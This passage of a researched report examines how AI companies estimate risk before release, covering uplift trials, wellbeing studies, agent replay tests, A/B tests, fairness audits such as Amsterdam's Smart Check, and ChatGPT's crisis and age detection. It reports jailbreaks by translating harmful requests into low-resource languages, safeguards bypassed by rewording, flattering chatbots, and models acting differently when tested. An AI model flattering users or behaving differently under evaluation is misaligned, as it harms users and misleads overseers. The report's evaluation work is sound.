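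An organisation can narrow the range by finding out what happened in well-chosen hidden cases. In experiments, Mansouri hid outcomes he already knew and then recovered about 16% of them. This removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when he picked the most informative cases, but only 16% when he picked at random. The method works when the outcome exists somewhere, as when a patient went to a different hospital, but not when a bank turned down a loan applicant, because there is no repayment record to find.

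Staged release creates the same gap, because a year without incidents among vetted users is weak evidence about the people the company kept out. The company could use a number like Γ to describe how much riskier those people might be, but it would have to get that number from a source other than its own logs.

### Release documents and insurance

AI companies seldom publish a probability of catastrophe when they release a model. For example, OpenAI's system card for o1 included many measurements of biological capability, but Murray and colleagues point out that it did not translate them into real-world risk. OpenAI now predicts rates of misbehaviour before a release and can check these forecasts within days. However, the forecasts cover behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary use, so they are of little help in estimating the risk of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid.

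To price risk, insurers usually estimate how often claims will occur and how large they will be, then simulate many possible years to see how often the total would exceed what they can pay. Corporate security teams do something similar with FAIR, a method that uses Monte Carlo simulation to express cyber risk as an expected yearly loss in money, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). There are few past claims for AI, so insurers have to rely more on scenarios.

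AI is awkward to insure because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for up to $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use one model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion.

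An insurer can protect itself by capping its payments or excluding AI from its policies. Firms or the public then bear the harm that the policy doesn't cover. A low premium may mean that the policy covers little, so a company should not treat it as evidence that its model is safe.

### Linked steps, adaptive attackers and missing scenarios

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack gives the right answer only if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and attackers complete each one 90% of the time against the half of firms with weak defences and 10% of the time against the half with strong defences. The average for each step is 50%, which multiplied over nine steps gives a success rate of 0.2%. The true rate is about 19%, because attackers who complete the first step have probably found a weak firm and are likely to complete each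 later step.

Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. In this example, the right answer for the second step is 82%. Experts may not adjust their answers that much, especially when an attacker can repeat a step several times and the expert has to combine the attempts mentally.

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. The ransomware gang Cl0p was known for stealing and encrypting data, but now increasingly just steals it, so a model of its earlier method overstates the number of steps it needs. The nine scenarios leave out improvements in defences, although firms will use AI too. The main difficulty for a release decision is that criminals will react to the safeguard itself. A filter that blocks 90% of today's harmful requests will not prevent 90% of the damage if the people it blocks reword their requests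 or move to another model.

Scenarios that nobody listed are harder still, because the method multiplies a baseline. If amateur hackers never attack uranium-processing plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it can't show what happens if AI makes such an attack possible. The researchers also preferred attacks that were already common and removed those they considered unrealistic. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it leaves out new kinds of attack that a more capable model might create. Wisakanto and colleagues try to find more of these scenarios by examining the system's features one by one, and recommend a generous margin for any they miss.

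A company that refuses to build a risk model still has to decide whether to release its AI system, and a verdict of "low risk" depends on the same guesses without stating them. Because the ransomware model is published, readers can find inconsistencies that a label such as "moderate risk" would hide. The historical estimate of 350 attempts a year assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed, while the table of steps gives 6.4%. At 6.4%, a group that makes 200 attempts a year has about 13 successes, or 1.3 per member, but the records suggested three or four per member. Matching the records at that rate would take about 550 attempts and raise the estimated yearly loss to about $280 million.

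Varying a model's inputs can also show which missing facts matter most. Raising the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 60% adds about $20 million to the yearly loss. Raising the number of criminal groups from 1 to 40, the plausible range, increases the loss from $10 million to $410 million. Better intelligence about these groups would therefore improve the estimate far more than another coding benchmark would.

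A manager might quote the $102 million without the range. Comparing safeguards is safer than relying on the total. If a safeguard halves the chance of one step and criminals don't adapt, it halves the expected loss whether there are 4 groups or 40. The company can therefore choose between two safeguards without knowing the number of groups, but it needs that number to judge whether the remaining loss is acceptable.

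## Controlled tests and trials before release

A company can replace some of the guesses in a risk model with measurements before release. The cleanest method is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to use either the AI system or something else, then compare the results. Because the groups are chosen by chance, a large difference between them probably comes from the system. The implications for release depend on the task people were given and what the other group had instead.

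### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than without it. In 2025 Anthropic measured it for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while another group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%:

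63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic's analysis treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible with groups this small, because the ratio would have reached 2.8 if one person in the control group had scored 25 points lower. With the control group at 25%, the ratio could not have reached 5, because even a perfect score is only four times that. A control group that does fairly well on its own limits how large the ratio can be.

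Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards, but released it with them as a precaution. The safeguards included filters that block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic needed to know whether it could still rule out the need for these safeguards, and the trial suited that question. The trial could not have shown that the model would make an attack succeed, because every participant made critical errors.

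Few companies ran such trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covered.

A good plan is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out, so some trials test whether a model helps people with practical work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude improved performance, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

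*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the work of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

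The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result does not show that AI gives no help. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly hinder novices or more than double their success, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely with mid-2025 models.

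### Why a planning test and a laboratory test can disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Anthropic gave partial credit for an incomplete plan, while Active Site's main result counted only people who finished. If Anthropic had counted only plans without a critical failure, both groups would have scored zero. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps instead, the AI group did better on 21 of 22.

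The rest comes from the difference between knowing what to do and being able to do it. On computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In a laboratory, novices also need manual skill and must notice when something is going wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on one of Active Site's tasks, and a novice may not know enough to spot them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

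Better planning produces more successes only if poor planning was holding people back. Suppose 25 of 100 novices can write a sound plan alone and 63 can with AI, but only six have the skill to carry one out. If skill is unrelated to planning ability, the expected number of successes rises from 1.5 to 3.8. If all six skilled people are among the 25 who could plan anyway, there are six successes with or without AI. A risk modeller who multiplies the chance of an attack by the uplift from a planning trial is assuming that skill and planning ability are unrelated.

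A planning trial is quick and probably overstates the danger, so it is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to add safeguards. A laboratory trial can show whether the assumptions behind that decision hold, but it is too slow to repeat for every launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before Active Site's trial ended, and the results came out six months later. Models have improved a lot since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case.

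For many launches, a company can instead compare the new model with one it has already assessed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two arguments for release based on such a comparison. The new model may be less capable than one that was safe without special safeguards, or about as capable as one whose safeguards it will share. If neither argument holds, the company can test whether the model removes a particular obstacle to an attack, such as a lack of laboratory skill, or simulate a large part of an attack.

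Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and reports that the new model is no more capable overall. Such a comparison takes little work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. It also requires tests that can still distinguish the two models. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models quickly came close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If two models both score 98%, the test cannot show which is more dangerous.

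### Trials of users' wellbeing

Loneliness is easier to study than a weapons attack because it is common and a questionnaire can measure it. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

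People who used the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, yet someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the fall could be due to the season or a holiday.

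The random assignment does support comparisons between versions. For the same amount of use, people assigned a voice version were slightly less lonely than those assigned text, although this advantage shrank with heavy use. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own. A trial like this can help a company decide which version to release, but it cannot show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

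In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a larger trial of one design choice, the chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to make five versions, from cold and formal to friendly and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

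The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health, but they made people sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. If that held for a product with ten million users, choosing the warm version would mean about 435,000 more people showing it. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect on attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

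To find out whether using AI at all makes people lonelier, researchers need a group that goes without it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users and paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and a control group to give them up for one day. The two-week group became about 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than the control group, a small effect, and reported seeing more people in person. Their broader wellbeing did not change. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

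The participants knew which group they were in. All of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who rely on it most probably never signed up. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, but no adjustment can show how people who never volunteered would have fared.

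A trial's result also depends on what the product is compared with. Studies reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, but that texting one every day helped less than texting another person. A company therefore has to test its own product against what its users would otherwise do. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app with 486 undergraduates, found small gains. Six weeks may be too short to reveal dependence that takes months to develop, and an average over healthy adults is weak evidence about minors or people in crisis.

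### Replaying past work on a new version

Many release decisions concern a new version of a system that people already use. OpenAI tests a candidate model by having it write the next reply in past conversations. This method suits a chatbot because each test needs only one reply. It is harder to use with an agent, which carries out a task in many steps. Once the new version does something the old one did not, the rest of the record no longer shows what would happen next.

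Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose a procedure for this problem:

1. Declare the change, the rule for approving it, and how to count a task that the new version stops early.
2. Replay each recorded task up to the point where the two versions first differ.
3. Keep the old result if they never differ, and use the declared value if the new version stops the task.
4. For the remaining tasks, find similar cases in the records, rerun the task from a saved copy of that moment, or work out the best and worst possible results.
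5. Apply the rule, or state what further evidence it needs.

They tested the procedure on an agent working in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The proposed change was a gate that blocks risky actions and lets the agent try something else. They had records of 7,200 tasks run without a gate and compared a lenient gate with a strict one. Their rule approved a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm occurred in at most 25% of tasks and 95% confident that the agent still succeeded in at least 37%.

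| Share of tasks with harm | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from old records | 24–35% | 10–45% |
| Estimate after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The old records could not settle whether to approve either gate, because the 25% limit falls inside both ranges. They did not show what the agent would do after a refusal, since no recorded task included one. Assuming that every refusal ended the task would have put the lenient gate just under 25% and led to its approval. Rerunning only the tasks that a gate would have interrupted gave the right answer for both gates, with 15% of the computing calls needed to test both live.

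The team sets the rule first for the same reason that a company should set a risk threshold in advance. Here it also has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and which tasks to include, so that it cannot quietly drop awkward tasks later.

Replacing the model is a bigger change than adding a gate. When the researchers tried a new model, it reproduced none of 99 recorded tasks, so they could not use the old records to test it and would have needed fresh runs from the beginning. Replay can show whether a change makes a system more harmful at the work it already does, but people may also use a more capable version for new kinds of work that the old records don't cover.

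### Live A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small random share of its users and compares them with people who still have the old one. It usually measures what its software records anyway, such as thumbs-up ratings, the length of conversations and how many people come back. These are real users with their own tasks, and there can be a great many of them. With 100,000 people in each group, one rating per person and an approval rate of about 70%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

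√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

An A/B test can show which version users prefer, but it is nearly useless for detecting rare harms. With 100,000 users in each group, a one-point rise in approval would stand out clearly. But if the new version doubled a serious harm from 1 in 100,000 users to 2 in 100,000, the company should expect one case in the old group and two in the new one, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance.

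People can prefer an AI that makes them worse off, because they rate how a reply felt at the time. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People rated the flattering version as more helpful than the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their real social lives after using it (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and 54.6% chose the flattering one. A company that went by ratings would have chosen the flattering version, even though it slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives.

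*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in feedback from Claude users. Conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This evidence is weaker than a trial because users chose which conversations to rate, but it comes from ordinary use.

A short test makes the problem worse. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. An A/B test lasting a few days would have recorded mostly the early enthusiasm. Counting return visits would not correct this, because dependent users come back as reliably as satisfied ones. A company that trusts these measures can release a version it soon regrets, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

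The random assignment is still valuable if the company measures something better. It could keep a small random group on the old version for several months and survey both groups about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people. Comparing their answers would come much closer to showing whether the new version is good for its users.

An A/B test is a small release, so the people in it bear whatever risk the new version carries, often without knowing they are using it. The company should therefore test for severe harm first and decide in advance which results would make it stop.

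### When the tested system differs from the released one

Uplift trials deliberately use a model without safeguards, so their results are not evidence of how well the safeguards work. The tested model can also differ from the released one by accident. In its 2025 uplift trial, Anthropic tested an early version of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. On a separate virology test, the final versions of both Claude 4 models did better than the versions without safeguards it had tested.

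The state of an agent's workspace can also affect how often it causes harm. In an experiment in *AGENT-RISK*, one agent hands its unfinished work to another. The second agent caused harm in 17.8% of tasks when tested from a clean start, but in 11.5% in the real handover. When the test started from the files the first agent had left, the rate was about 12%. The clean test overstated the danger here, but a messier workspace could just as well have made the second agent more harmful.

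A company can close some of the gaps between testing and real use by repeating its quicker tests on the exact system it plans to release, with the same instructions, tools, memory and filters, though models may still recognise a test and behave differently. It would have to repeat those tests whenever it changes any part of that system. An update to a chatbot's instructions can reach every user within hours, while the trial that supported the original release may have taken months.

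## Audits and usage data on groups at higher risk

Even a test of the exact system a company plans to release can miss a problem that falls mainly on one small group. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the people in a group that makes up 2% of its users, and 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall failure rate is

(0.02 × 10%) + (0.98 × 0.5%) = 0.69%

The group suffers 29% of all the failures.

Breaking down the results of an ordinary test gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate for this group. A random sample of 5,000 users would contain about 100 members of the group. If the chatbot failed ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the group's failure rate would be about 5% to 18%, which is 10 to 36 times the rate for other users.

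### Larger samples and stricter targets

The usual remedy is oversampling, which means making a group's share of the test larger than its share of users. If the company tests 1,000 members and 4,000 other users, and the chatbot fails 100 of the members, the range for the group's failure rate narrows to about 8% to 12%. A random sample would need 50,000 users to include 1,000 members. The raw failure rate in the oversampled test would be about 2.4%, so the company has to weight each group by its real share of users to get the overall rate of 0.69%.

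The company can also set a worst-group target, a limit that every group must meet separately. With a limit of 2%, the chatbot fails because of the group's rate, even though its average passes. But the more groups a company tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show a high failure rate by chance. If 50 groups all had a true failure rate of 2%, and the company tested 100 people from each, there would be a 93% chance that at least one group showed a rate of 5% or more. Testing a new sample from that group would usually show whether the problem is real.

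Some disparities appear only when two traits are considered together. Suppose a fraud tool wrongly flags 5% of native-born women and of immigrant men, but 15% of native-born men and of immigrant women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for men, women, immigrants and the native-born alike, so an audit that checked sex and origin separately would miss the disparity.

For decisions such as hiring, auditors often use the impact ratio:

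impact ratio = a group's rate of favourable outcomes ÷ the rate for the most favoured group

Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. The rule is a poor guide to rare harms. In the chatbot example, the group gets a good result 90% of the time and other users 99.5% of the time. The ratio is about 0.9, so the chatbot passes, even though it fails the group 20 times as often as other users.

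### Why fairness measures conflict

Auditors also have to choose which error to compare. Amsterdam faced this choice with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* comes from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. It gives these results for the first version of the model:

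| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have been unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

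The measures disagree because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data, and 60% of the others, had applications that warranted investigation. If *p* is the base rate, *D* is the false discovery rate and *T* is the share of applications warranting investigation that the model catches, then

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*D* ÷ (1 − *D*)] × *T*

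Suppose the city had adjusted the model so that, in both groups, a third of flags were wrong and it caught 60% of the cases that warranted a flag. The false positive rate would be about 27% for Dutch applicants and 45% for the others. To equalise those rates, the city would have to let the share of wrong flags or the share of cases caught differ between the groups. It could avoid this only if the groups had equal base rates or the model made no false accusations.

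When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can satisfy every measure of bias at once, but a bad model can improve on several of them by becoming more accurate. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The base rates may also be unreliable, because they came from past investigations and the city admitted that staff had applied the label "investigation worthy" subjectively. If caseworkers had judged foreigners more harshly, part of the gap between 47% and 60% would reflect that harsher judgement rather than the applicants' behaviour.

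Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

### Smart Check from first test to cancellation

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

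Staff first ran the model on about a year of earlier applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented the bias, because other characteristics can be correlated with nationality.

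The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the opposite. This weakened the association in the data between errors and traits common among migrants, and after retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But parents were at a greater disadvantage than before. The city missed this because its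 bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' first check from June to August, but MIT Technology Review says a human reviewed the same applications and gives March as the planned start. Both report that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding applications with real problems, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

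The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in its training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. This new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 women and 12.3% of 800 men, the gap would be 2.7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, which is too small a gap to rule out chance.

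Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to work on it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

Critics had wanted the pilot to stop much earlier. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected in March 2022 that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave undetected bias against groups such as migrant women. The pilot was too small to check for this reliably. Five traits with two values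 each make 32 combinations, with about 50 applications per combination on average. If 5 of 50 people were wrongly flagged, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

Stopping was the right decision on this evidence, because the tool was no more accurate than the staff and may have been unfair. But it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

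### ChatGPT users in crisis

Amsterdam could list its applicants by nationality, but a chatbot company has to identify its most vulnerable users from what they write. At first, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

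The company published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column below applies them to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
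| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. The rows also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since many of these people would have been in crisis even if they hadn't used it.

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign, had clinicians review them, and used automated systems to look for matches in real conversations. Because these conditions are so rare, small detection errors can greatly change the measured rate. If 0.07% of users really showed signs of psychosis, and the system caught all of them but also flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, the measured rate would be about 0.17%. If it flagged no one wrongly but missed half of the real cases, the rate would be 0.035%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. It also acknowledged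 in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

A random sample of 5,000 users would include only seven or eight with signs of suicidal planning, so OpenAI also tests new models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so the scores depend partly on who does the grading. OpenAI's figures measure only the model's answers and don't show whether users were safer afterwards.

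An April 2026 article in the health publication STAT, summarised in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), still relied on the October 2025 rates. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September. At one billion, the same rates would mean 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The real numbers could be quite different. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later measurements might not be comparable.

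### Predicting who is a minor

OpenAI also has to identify minors, many of whom give a false age. *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the more restricted version. Since August 2026, that version has been ChatGPT for Teens, which limits violent and sexual role play, among other things.

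Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for families, pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had published no error rates for the system when the teen version came out. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of tests, as summarised in NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases*.

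If 100 million of a billion users were minors, a system that misjudged 12% of minors as adults would give 12 million of them the adult version. The company could lower that number by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but more adults would then get the teen version. If the system also misjudged 5% of the 900 million adults, 45 million of them would get the teen version and would make up about a third of its users.

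In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers tried to trigger age prediction on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 messages on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, sometimes saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. The sample of a few new accounts is too small to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI's system may need a longer account history. But the test shows that a child who lies about their age at sign-up can go at least a week without the teen protections.

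### What parents and teenagers get

Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. OpenAI told Engadget that employees review every flagged conversation and that it aims to alert parents within an hour. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with disturbing messages.

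Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This explains some of the failures but not all, because some accounts had been linked for longer. In weeks of other testing, the organisation received four alerts. The two before the August launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Many families never link accounts, so they cannot receive alerts.

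The same testers sent 201 messages that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a referral to professional help, once before the launch of the teen version and once after it. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but the average conceals much larger changes:

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
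| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

A hotline is only one form of help, and the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so some of the changes may come from an update to the underlying model instead of the teen settings. Even so, someone who approved the new version because the average had fallen by ten points could have missed that hotline referrals for depression had almost disappeared.

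The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, reported a worse result in November. In its tests, 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, and simple tricks to get around the safeguards raised the figure to 82%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The replies included ways to self-harm, although Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT generally refused to give these. The two groups used different prompts, both chosen to expose problems, so neither result measures how often an ordinary teenager would receive a harmful reply.

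### The postponed adult mode

Age prediction became a condition for another release, erotica for adults in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. When people objected, he replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The feature would have allowed sexual conversations but not explicit images, audio or video, and OpenAI planned to launch it in early 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

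In January, OpenAI's council of outside wellbeing experts unanimously opposed its plan for an erotic mode, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that their two main reasons were that minors would find a way in and that adults could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

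A better age check would answer the first objection, but the 12% error rate shows that OpenAI was far from having one. Even a perfect check would leave the second unanswered, because it would still admit lonely adults. To address that objection, OpenAI would need a trial that followed users for months and looked separately at those already at risk.

OpenAI first delayed the feature and then shelved it indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to TechRadar's *'This was never just about sex'*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that it still had no launch date in September 2026. The advisers had no veto, so it is hard to know how much their vote mattered compared with the technical problems and investors' concerns.

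### Languages with fewer speakers online

An average can also hide higher risk to speakers of some languages. Developers have far more English text than Zulu text for teaching a model what to refuse, and more staff who can check the answers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 complied with 79% of them in at least one of the four languages, compared with under 1% in English. Some of the difference arises because an attacker who tries four languages gets four chances. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since, so 79% is not a reliable estimate for current models, but a company can repeat the test at little cost before each release.

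Translated tests work less well for users in distress. Torney points out that teenagers in the United States talk about distress differently from those in the Netherlands or Singapore. A message translated from English keeps the American phrasing, so a model could pass the test and still miss distress in what a Dutch teenager writes. A company would need native speakers to write the messages and judge the replies. Common Sense Media ran all its tests from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, so its results may not hold elsewhere.

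### Privacy and the cost of protection

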